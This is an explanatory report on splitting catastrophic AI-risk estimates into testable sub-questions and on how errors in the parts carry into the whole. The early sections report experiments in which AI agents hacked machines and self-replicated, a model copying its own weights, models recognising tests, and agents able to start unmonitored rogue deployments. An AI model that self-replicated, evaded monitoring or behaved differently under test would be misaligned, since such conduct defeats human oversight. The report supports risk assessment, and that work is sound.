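# Breaking the question of whether an AI model poses catastrophic risk into testable parts

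## What it means to break a catastrophic-risk question into parts

In risk assessment, decomposition means splitting one hard question into smaller ones and combining the answers by a stated rule. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of a reactor accident, and intelligence analysts and forecasters use versions of it for wars and elections. AI developers and outside evaluators now use it to assess whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, and some developers publish the resulting arguments as risk reports. The alternative is a holistic estimate, a single judgment of the whole question.

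Researchers don't agree on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts "extreme" harm at roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and also counts severe disruption of the political order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as its example. Some forecasting studies cover only human extinction. Readers can infer little about one threshold from an estimate for another, so the threshold has to be part of the question.

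### Why nobody can test the whole question

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that assessors would ideally test every step under conditions close to real deployment, or have a record of past incidents to count. For AI, they find that the historical data is lacking and that such realistic tests are intractable. No AI model has yet caused harm on the scales above, and a few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the next model, because the models kept changing during those years.

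Researchers also cannot test for a catastrophe by deliberately causing one. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a poorly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself could lead to actual spread. Extinction cannot be tested this way at all, because no one would survive to record the result.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also points out that the most severe behaviour may show up only in a very few edge cases, which makes it hard to sample. Suppose an evaluator runs a model a thousand times in situations where it could misbehave, and sees no misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves on 3 in every thousand runs would still pass that test about one time in twenty. At a million such runs a day, it would misbehave about three thousand times.

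Forecasters can check their answers to ordinary questions much more easily than their answers to questions about catastrophic risk. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), at the company FutureSearch, used AI agents to generate 1,499 forecasting questions and to resolve them several months later, so anyone who forecast badly on those could find out. The question "Will this model cause a catastrophe?" either stays open for years or resolves too late to help. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research, calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Loss of control here means AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path back.

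### One worry, five sub-questions

Take a specific worry. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act on computers, copies itself to outside machines and goes on to cause large-scale harm. An assessor can split this into five sub-questions:

1. Can the model do it?
2. Would it try?
3. Would it have the opportunity?
4. Would the safeguards fail?
5. Would the harm be catastrophic?

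There are many other ways to split the question. Shevlane and colleagues used only two parts, what a model can do and what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added the environment in which people deploy the model. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, divides the question into means, motive and opportunity, and puts safeguards under opportunity.

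Of the five sub-questions, whether the model can do it is the easiest to test. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, May 2026) describes experiments by Palisade Research, a US group. Each model had to find a security flaw in another computer, break in, and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end graphics processor, also reached 33%, and in one run it spread across computers in four countries in under three hours. Three months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, so answers to this sub-question go out of date quickly.

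The 81% needs careful interpretation, though, because the researchers planted the security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their models' files, so Claude and GPT installed Qwen's instead. In a real escape, Claude would also have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a step the experiment left out.

It is harder to test whether a model would try. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that the Palisade experiment measures the ability to self-replicate and not the propensity, since the researchers instructed the agents to do it. Evaluators can also give a model the chance to misbehave and watch what it does. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. Such a result shows that the behaviour can occur, but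 failing to observe it is much weaker evidence that it can't, because some models recognise tests. Singapore AISI reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst that the model might do, and evaluators have to forecast how much worse it could be.

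Whether a model has the opportunity to cause harm depends partly on facts a developer can look up. Bengio and colleagues list how critical the connected systems are, what resources the model can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. A developer can check these for its own deployments today, but can only forecast what its customers will connect next year. Outsiders depend on what the developer lets them see. METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally, but the terms let any company redact its information or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication.

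Safeguards can be tested only in part. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, can measure how often monitoring catches the attacks they think of, but they can only forecast how well it would work against attacks a capable model came up with. METR combined such tests with its other evidence and concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust.

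The answer to the last sub-question rests mostly on argument. In a simulator built by Palisade, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulator assumed an unlimited supply of targets as weak as the test machines. The Decoder reports that the researchers call this an upper limit. To show that even 13,000 copies would lead to catastrophe, someone has to argue what the copies would do next and why defenders would fail to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for any one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole pathway.

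### Combining the answers

To turn five answers into one, an assessor needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer chains work the same way. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, for one model over one year.

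| Sub-question | Where an answer comes from now | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Direct tests | 0.8 |
| Would it try? | Some tests, mostly forecast | 0.1 |
| Would it have the opportunity? | Inspection now, forecast for later use | 0.5 |
| Would the safeguards fail? | Tests of known attacks, forecast for new ones | 0.2 |
| Would the harm be catastrophic? | Argument and expert judgment | 0.05 |

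The product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, which is one chance in 2,500.

Each probability in the chain has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that monitoring misses 5% of escape attempts across all the models a team has tested, most of which are clumsy. A model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at avoiding notice, so the miss rate for such models might be 20%. An assessor who uses 5% instead of 20% gets an answer of 0.01%, which is four times too low, and errors like this can compound along the chain.

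A conjunctive decomposition splits the question into steps that must all happen, so the overall probability can't be higher than that of the least likely step. A disjunctive decomposition splits it into alternative routes, any one of which is enough. The assessor finds the overall probability by subtracting the chance that every route fails from 1, and the result can't be lower than the probability of the most likely route.

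The first row of the table contains an example of this. A model might get a copy running elsewhere by renting a server, breaking into one, or persuading a person to host it. If the chances that it could manage these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and the three are independent, the chance that it can manage none is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196. The chance that it can manage at least one is 1 − 0.196 = 0.804, which the table rounds to 0.8. Adding the three would give 1.2, an impossible probability. If one underlying skill decides all three, so that a model unable to break in would also fail at the other two, the chance of at least one drops to 0.6.

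Treating one possible route as a required step can badly distort a risk estimate. One of the steps that Bengio and colleagues said models could not reliably complete was passing the identity checks required to rent a cloud server. The Palisade agents never faced an identity check, because they broke into machines instead of renting them. Multiplying in a small probability of passing the check would have made the overall estimate too low, even if that probability was accurate.

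People also disagree about which structure fits the problem as a whole. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two views of existential risk from AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model has six conditions that must all hold, while the AI researcher Nate Soares thinks any one of several conditions would be enough. The entry calls both kinds of model simplifications. Most realistic scenarios mix them, as the five-step chain does once its first step contains three routes.

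### Checking an estimate against events

Suppose a second assessor estimates the overall risk at 1% without splitting the question. That is 25 times the product of the chain (0.01 ÷ 0.0004). The chain may omit some routes, or the overall estimate may reflect general unease more than any mechanism, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

For ordinary questions, there are two standard ways to compare forecasters. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 20% on fifty questions, about ten of those events should occur; if only four do, the forecasts were too high. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the forecasts are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first event happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09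 and 0.01, and their mean is about 0.047. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Neither measure is much use for judging forecasts of a catastrophe. An assessor would have to watch about 2,500 comparable models for a year each to expect even one event with a yearly probability of 1 in 2,500. The Brier score barely separates the two forecasts if the year passes without disaster. The forecast of 0.04% scores 0.00000016 and the forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, so both assessors look almost perfect even though one put the risk 25 times higher than the other.

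Sub-questions near the start of the chain are easier to score. For example, a forecast of whether the next model will beat 81% on the Palisade test can be checked within months. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust the same forecaster on the later steps, but not a strong one, because predicting a test result and judging how defenders would respond to thousands of rogue copies are rather different skills.

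### Two reasons to split

One reason to split the question is to get a more accurate estimate. People may judge small, concrete questions better than large, vague ones, and data may exist for some of the small ones. Researchers can check whether splitting improves accuracy only on questions with known answers. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on AI risk, but they do not claim that numerical methods are more accurate than the alternatives, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

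The other reason is to find out where people disagree, or what to test next, and the final number matters much less for this. Two assessors might have holistic estimates of 0.04% and 0.4%, then fill in the table separately and find that they agree on every row but the last, where one puts 0.05 and the other 0.5. More capability tests would not bring their estimates any closer. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests a version of this exercise in which you put your own probabilities into someone else's decomposition and calculate the result. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to list four to eight sub-questions and pick out the "cruxes", the ones on which reasonable forecasters would disagree.

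The Forecasting Research Institute measured how useful such questions are in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, which events would most change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each outcome would change their estimates. Each question's score depends on the average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For example, a forecaster who starts at 5% might jump to 50% after an event to which she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance. That question would move her estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. An event with a 40% chance that would raise her estimate only to 8% would move it by 2.4 points on average, counting the drop to 3% if the event doesn't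 happen.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). There were only eight forecasters, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. "Informative" here means that people expected the answers to change their minds. Nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds, or whether they would be right to do so.

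The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger would be swayed by different evidence. The worried group's top cruxes tended to concern alignment, roughly whether developers can make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

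A sub-question can also expose a disagreement about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower the estimated risk. In *Conditional Trees*, experts rated extinction more than twice as likely if there was first a "warning shot" in which AI systems stripped many people of basic rights or assets. A reader, Will Aldred, objected that a warning shot might frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions. It added that the worried group's estimate went down in its other study, where the warning shots killed large numbers of people or caused great damage.

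## How errors in the parts carry into the whole

Every probability an assessor puts into a chain is somewhat wrong, and multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. The result can be too low or too high, depending on the kind of error and on how the assessor has split the question. Most examples here use a chain of six steps with invented probabilities.

### Random error

When multiplying probabilities, it is easiest to measure errors as factors. If a step's true probability is 4%, estimates of 2% and 8% are both off by a factor of 2. Suppose the estimates of all six steps are typically off by a factor of 2, some too high and some too low, meaning that about two-thirds of such estimates fall between half and double the true value.

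Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the whole becomes the sum of the six errors in the parts. If those errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the sum is typically √6 (about 2.45) times the size of one error. With each part typically off by a factor of 2, the whole is then typically off by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. If all six errors are the same size and go in the same direction, nothing cancels and the factor is 2^6 = 64.

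In real cases, the errors are probably partly correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exponent √6 becomes √(6 × (1 + 5ρ)). A correlation of 0.2 gives a combined error of a factor of 11, and 0.5 gives 24. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives a smaller example, in which two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If one were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product would be only 4% too low.

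Correlated errors are easy to produce. A test that fails to bring out a model's full abilities will make an assessor underestimate both the chance that the model can escape and the chance that it can get past the safeguards. An assessor's general optimism or pessimism can affect the estimates in every row.

In the previous section, the five-step chain gave 0.04% and the second assessor gave 1%, a difference of a factor of 25. If each of the five numbers is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 4.7. If the errors also follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the product would be off by a factor of 25 or more, in either direction, about 4% of the time. With fully correlated errors, that would rise to about 35%. Errors of a factor of 2 in each number could therefore easily explain the gap, but only if they had a common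 cause.

An estimate can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction only if the true probability is 0.5 or less. If a step's true probability is 0.9, an assessor can estimate it as 0.45 but not as 1.8. Large errors on likely steps can therefore only lower the product.

### When splitting reduces random error

MacGregor and Armstrong say that for a good split, the whole should be hard to estimate, the errors in the parts should be smaller in relative terms than the error in the whole, and the errors in the parts should not have a strong positive correlation. By the same arithmetic, if an estimate of the whole is typically off by a factor of 10, estimates of six parts with independent errors must each typically be within a factor of about 2.6 just to match it. If the errors are fully correlated, each estimate must typically be within a factor of about 1.5.

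Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, compared direct estimates with estimates combined from separate judgments. They used a measurement model from psychometrics, the theory behind psychological tests, which treats an answer as a true value plus some error. They derived the random error of a combined estimate from the characteristics of the judgments that go into it, and expressed the effect of splitting the question as a percentage change from the error of a direct estimate.

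Kleinmuntz, in *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, describes experiments on one common type of split, in which people judge an event's probability under different background conditions and a formula combines the answers. Take an assessor who wants the probability that a safeguard will fail, and who thinks it depends on whether the attacker has inside help:

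P(failure) = P(help) × P(failure given help) + P(no help) × P(failure given no help)

The overall probability is a weighted average of two conditional probabilities, one with inside help and one without. Suppose each of the assessor's judgments, including a direct estimate of the overall probability, has a typical random error of 10 percentage points, independent of the others. If she knows the chance of inside help is exactly 50%, the errors in her two conditional judgments partly cancel, and the typical error of the overall probability falls to 7.1 points, 29% less than that of a direct estimate.

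If she also has to judge the chance of inside help, whether splitting reduces the error depends on how much difference the help makes. With failure probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the typical error is 7.5 points, which is still smaller than without splitting. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is 10.8 points, slightly larger than without splitting, because a mistake about inside help moves the answer much further.

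This example holds the error of each judgment fixed, which may understate the benefit of the second split, because knowing whether there is inside help might make the failure probability much easier to judge. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, built a model in which the choice of background events affects both the conditional averages and the spread around them. Their results agree with the conventional wisdom of decision analysts when the assessor can estimate the probabilities of the background events reasonably precisely. Assessors of AI risk often can't meet that condition, because they have little idea how likely the background events are.

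### How finely to split

If each part has an independent error of the same size, adding more parts reduces the error of their simple average but increases the error of their product, measured as a factor.

*Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992) reports an experiment in which ratings of the parts are averaged into an overall score. People rated six hypothetical jobs, either overall or on as many as twelve separate attributes, and rated them again two weeks later. The more attributes they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, though each added attribute helped less than the one before. Splitting the judgment into attributes did not clearly make people more consistent about which jobs they preferred.

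A chain of required steps has none of this averaging, so a finer split helps only if it makes each step easier to judge. Suppose a holistic estimate is typically off by a factor of 10. An assessor who splits the question into two independent steps can match that accuracy if she is typically off by a factor of 5.1 on each. With twelve steps, her typical error on each can be no more than a factor of 1.9. Assessors who split "would the safeguards fail?" into ten smaller questions may know no more about any of them than they did about the original question.

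*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) makes a related criticism of earlier theory on weighted averages, which assumed that the precision of each judgment stays the same however many background events the forecaster uses. This assumption is unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and sometimes helps only near the best number of parts.

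Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, found that the number of parts and how they are recombined can both significantly affect the final estimate. Two assessors with the same knowledge can therefore disagree about a risk just because one divided it into more parts.

### The pull toward the middle

The errors discussed so far are as likely to be high as low, but some habits of judgment push estimates in a predictable direction. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too low when a quantity is very large, and too high when it is very small, such as one in 10 million. Surveys that ask people for probabilities also get a heap of answers at 50%. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) calls this heap a robust finding and says it suggests that some of the answers are uninformative.

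An assessor who moves every probability a quarter of the way toward 0.5 would report 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.1 as 0.2.

- If all six steps are truly at 0.9, the true product is 0.9^6, or 53%. She gets 0.8^6, or 26%.
- If all six are truly at 0.1, the true product is one in a million. She gets 0.2^6, or 64 in a million.

The same habit halves her answer for the likely chain and makes it 64 times too high for the unlikely one. In a mixed chain, the two errors can cancel. With five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the true product is 5.9% and hers is 6.6%. Hers is slightly high because it takes nearly six understated likely steps to offset one overstated unlikely step.

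Suppose the same assessor estimated the whole risk without splitting it and moved her estimate a quarter of the way toward 50%. She would report a true risk of 53% as 52%, which is almost exactly right, while her chain gives half the true figure. But she would report a true risk of one in a million as 12.5%, which is much further off than the chain's 64 in a million. Nobody is likely to follow such a simple rule all the way down to one in a million. Still, the example illustrates why MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with extreme and uncertain values, because the assessor never has to judge an extreme number directly.

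An answer of 50% is especially misleading in a chain of required steps. Someone who has no idea about any of six steps and assigns each 50% gets an overall probability of 1.6%, or 0.1% with ten steps. If they had instead listed six independent alternative routes, the same answers would give 98%. None of these figures contains any information about the risk, even though 0.1% looks reassuring and 98% looks alarming.

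People can also give probabilities that are too extreme. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by judging conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers think this was partly because combining reduced a tendency toward overly extreme judgments. A weighted average moderates extreme answers because it falls between the answers that go into it, but a product doesn't. If six steps each have a true probability of 0.8 and an assessor reports 0.9 for each, the product rises from 26% to 53%. If each true probability is 0.2 and she reports 0.1, the product falls from 64 in a million to one in a million.

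### Uncertainty that several steps share

An assessor can also have the right average for every step and still get the wrong product. For example, four steps might all depend on whether the model is much more capable than its tests suggest, which she doesn't know. Each step has a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5^4, or about 6%.

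The correct method is to multiply within each case first and then average:

(0.9^4 + 0.1^4) / 2 = (0.6561 + 0.0001) / 2 ≈ 0.33

The true figure is 33%, more than five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the model is highly capable.

The chain rule gives the same answer if she conditions each step on the ones before it. The first step has a probability of 0.5. Once it has happened, the model is probably the capable kind, so the second step has a probability of 0.82. The third has a probability of 0.89 and the fourth 0.90, and the product of the four is again 33%. Her mistake was to keep using 0.5 for the later steps, even though the earlier ones had given her evidence about the model.

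For two uncertain probabilities p and q, the general formula is:

average of (p × q) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive when p and q tend to be high together, and multiplying their averages then gives too low a figure. It is negative when whatever raises one lowers the other, and the figure is then too high. For example, a rogue agent that works slowly and on a small scale may be harder to detect but will probably do less damage. If two of the four steps have a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1, and the assessor doesn't know which pair is which, each step still averages 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives her 6%, which is much higher than the true product of 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.8%.

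The direction of the error also reverses for alternative routes, where assuming independence makes the risk look too large. If four routes all have a 90% chance of working or all have a 10% chance, and the two cases are equally likely, the chance that at least one works is 67%. Treating them as independent routes with a 50% chance each gives 94%. Engineers meet the same problem in common-cause failure, when one event defeats several safeguards that they had counted as separate. An accident requires all of those safeguards to fail, so counting them as independent makes the risk look too small.

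### Missing routes and overlapping routes

A chain describes one way for the outcome to happen. An assessor might write down a route with three steps at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 and correctly calculate its probability as 1%. If there are five other independent routes, each also at 1%, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%

An assessor who reports 1% for the whole question has made no mistake in any step, but her answer is still about six times too low. Checking the three probabilities more carefully would not reveal the problem. She could add a row for "any other route", but it would need a single overall estimate, since she can't split up routes she hasn't thought of. An agent's freedom to try again after failing can have a similar effect.

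Leaving out a required step makes the estimate too high. If the listed route also needs a fourth step with a probability of 50%, its true probability is 0.5%, not 1%.

Adding up the probabilities of the routes also gives too high a figure if two or more routes can succeed together. For six independent routes at 1%, the sum is 6%, which is close enough to the correct 5.9% for most purposes. For six independent routes at 30%, the sum is 180%, while the correct figure is 88%. Even with small probabilities, the sum can be far too high if the routes have a common cause. If all six 1% routes succeed whenever the same rare security lapse happens, and never otherwise, the chance of at least one success is only 1%.

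The sum of the routes' probabilities is an upper limit on the total risk, and the probability of the most likely route is a lower limit. With six routes at 1% each, the total risk is between 1% and 6%. To narrow that range, the assessor needs to know how the routes are related.

Critics of long chains use the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. The mistake may be underestimating those probabilities, failing to condition each one on the earlier stages, or including stages that aren't really required, and critics often have several of these in mind at once. People disagree about how common the fallacy is.

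### When the argument itself is wrong

Nobody can list every route, and an analysis can also fail because of a wrong theory or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that the report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

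P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Apply this to a chain that gives one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall probability is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure from the chain. Almost all of it comes from the second half of the formula, so refining the six numbers in the chain would hardly change it.

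To gauge how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers. It estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are only a rough guide to risk assessments. Ord and colleagues also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the experts were well trained and the stakes were high. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

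An argument with more steps has more places for an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it could produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into strange matter. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk estimate.

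A 0.3% chance of error makes the collider dangerous only if disaster is likely enough when the argument fails. For the possible error to add more than two in a billion to the total risk, the chance of disaster in that case has to be above roughly one in 1.5 million.

The experts' safety argument had an important flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon have survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed the flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier figure.

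The problem is worst when the reported probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself, so a reader's estimate should depend almost entirely on what would happen if the argument failed.

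Nobody knows how to estimate P(X given not A), as Ord and colleagues say themselves. The number used for it is a holistic estimate, so an assessor who splits a question and then allows for a faulty split still relies on an unsplit judgment. In the previous section's example, the assessor who built the five-step chain might give a 10% chance that the chain is badly wrong, and accept the second assessor's 1% in that case. Her estimate would rise from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and most of the new figure would come from the second assessor's judgment.

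Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but note that an extremely low estimate has almost no room to fall. Higher estimates can fall. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is then 1%, the combined estimate is about 9.9%. An estimate very close to certainty also falls. If a chain puts an outcome at 99.9999%, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the outcome is then a coin flip, the combined estimate is about 99.5%.

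A second argument can help if it doesn't rely on the same assumptions as the first. Suppose two independent arguments each imply a risk of one in a million, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if both are wrong. Both are wrong one time in 10,000, so the overall risk is about two in a million, compared with 101 in a million for a single argument. If a flaw that invalidates the first argument has a 10% chance of also invalidating the second, the overall risk is 11 in a million. In AI safety, a test of what a model tends to do and a test of whether monitoring would catch it may both depend on the model not recognising tests. An assessor who treats them as independent would then be too confident.

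### Which way each error goes

The directions below are for the final probability of the harmful outcome.

| Error | Usual direction | When it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors | Either way; about a factor of 5.5 for six steps off by 2 | No fixed direction, but large errors on likely steps can only lower the product |
| Correlated errors | The direction of the shared mistake; up to a factor of 64 for the same six steps | When the shared mistake goes the other way |
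| Pull toward the middle in a chain | Too low if the steps are likely | Too high if the steps are unlikely, or if likely steps are reported as too extreme |
| Multiplying averages when steps share an uncertainty | Too low | Too high if what makes one step likelier makes another less likely, or if the parts are alternative routes |
| Leaving out part of the structure | Too low if it is an alternative route | Too high if it is a required step |
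| Adding overlapping routes | Too high | Never; the sum is exact if the routes exclude one another |
| Ignoring the chance that the argument is wrong | Too low for very small results | Too high if the risk would be lower with the argument wrong than with it sound |

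## Experiments on splitting an estimate into parts

Experiments are needed to show how large people's errors usually are and whether splitting a question reduces them, because arithmetic gives only the direction of each error. Since the 1970s, researchers have mostly studied this with questions whose answers they could look up. Typically, one group estimates a quantity directly while another estimates its parts, and a formula combines the parts.

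### Estimating quantities

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an experiment on splitting estimates with 151 students at the Wharton School. One question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students with the split version instead estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour. The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10.

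The researchers tested three sets of students, which gave 13 comparisons between the two versions. Splitting increased the median error in only one of them, from 5.9 to 6.0. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones, even though the split version required 14 separate guesses. Splitting generally helped most on the hardest questions and made almost no difference on the easiest one, about the number of families in the United States.

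MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, asked 16 questions of this kind and gave five groups different amounts of help. One group received a full formula. Another received the formula's parts without instructions for combining them. Two groups had to list the relevant factors themselves, and one of these also had to estimate each factor before answering. The last group had no help. In general, people who had more structure gave more accurate answers and agreed more with one another.

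MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helped only when the answer was a very large number that people knew little about. To check, they sorted the questions from the 1988 study. For six questions with large, uncertain answers, splitting reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five questions about smaller, more familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, splitting increased the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

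They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper, and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of 10 problems. They report 1,078 estimates, although the sample sizes in their table of results add up to 986. These are the average error ratios (geometric means):

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
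| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
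| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant. Splitting helped in four of those cases (the coin, the area, the car accidents and the wheat) and hurt in the fifth, the Argentine immigrants. The coin is a small exception to the researchers' rule about large numbers.

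MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is misleading because the figure is the median difference between the error ratios (19.78). Dividing one ratio by the other gives a 50-fold improvement for car accidents, but less than 2-fold for shoes and trousers, and a loss of accuracy for *TV Guide*. The two middle values of the six results are 1.7 and 6.6.

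The wheat problem met all three of the researchers' conditions for a good split, given in the previous section: the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts are not strongly correlated. In the problem about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors in the parts were not independent. The middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of about 10 when people estimated the total directly and nearly 140 when they split it.

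MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial with about 20 people to find out whether the answer is likely to be a very large number. If so, the analyst should compare how much the direct and split estimates vary, and use the direct ones if they vary less. Assessors of catastrophic risk could apply this test without knowing the true answer, but it would have picked the worse estimates for the car accidents. The people who answered directly agreed fairly well on a number that was much too low, while the split estimates varied more but were about 50 times closer to the truth.

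Splitting also didn't produce more answers that were nearly right. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of split estimates fell within 10% of the true value. The gain came mostly from avoiding enormous errors, which is probably what matters most when the question is whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. Both groups were badly overconfident. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the true value, and people who used the split version expected 32.6%.

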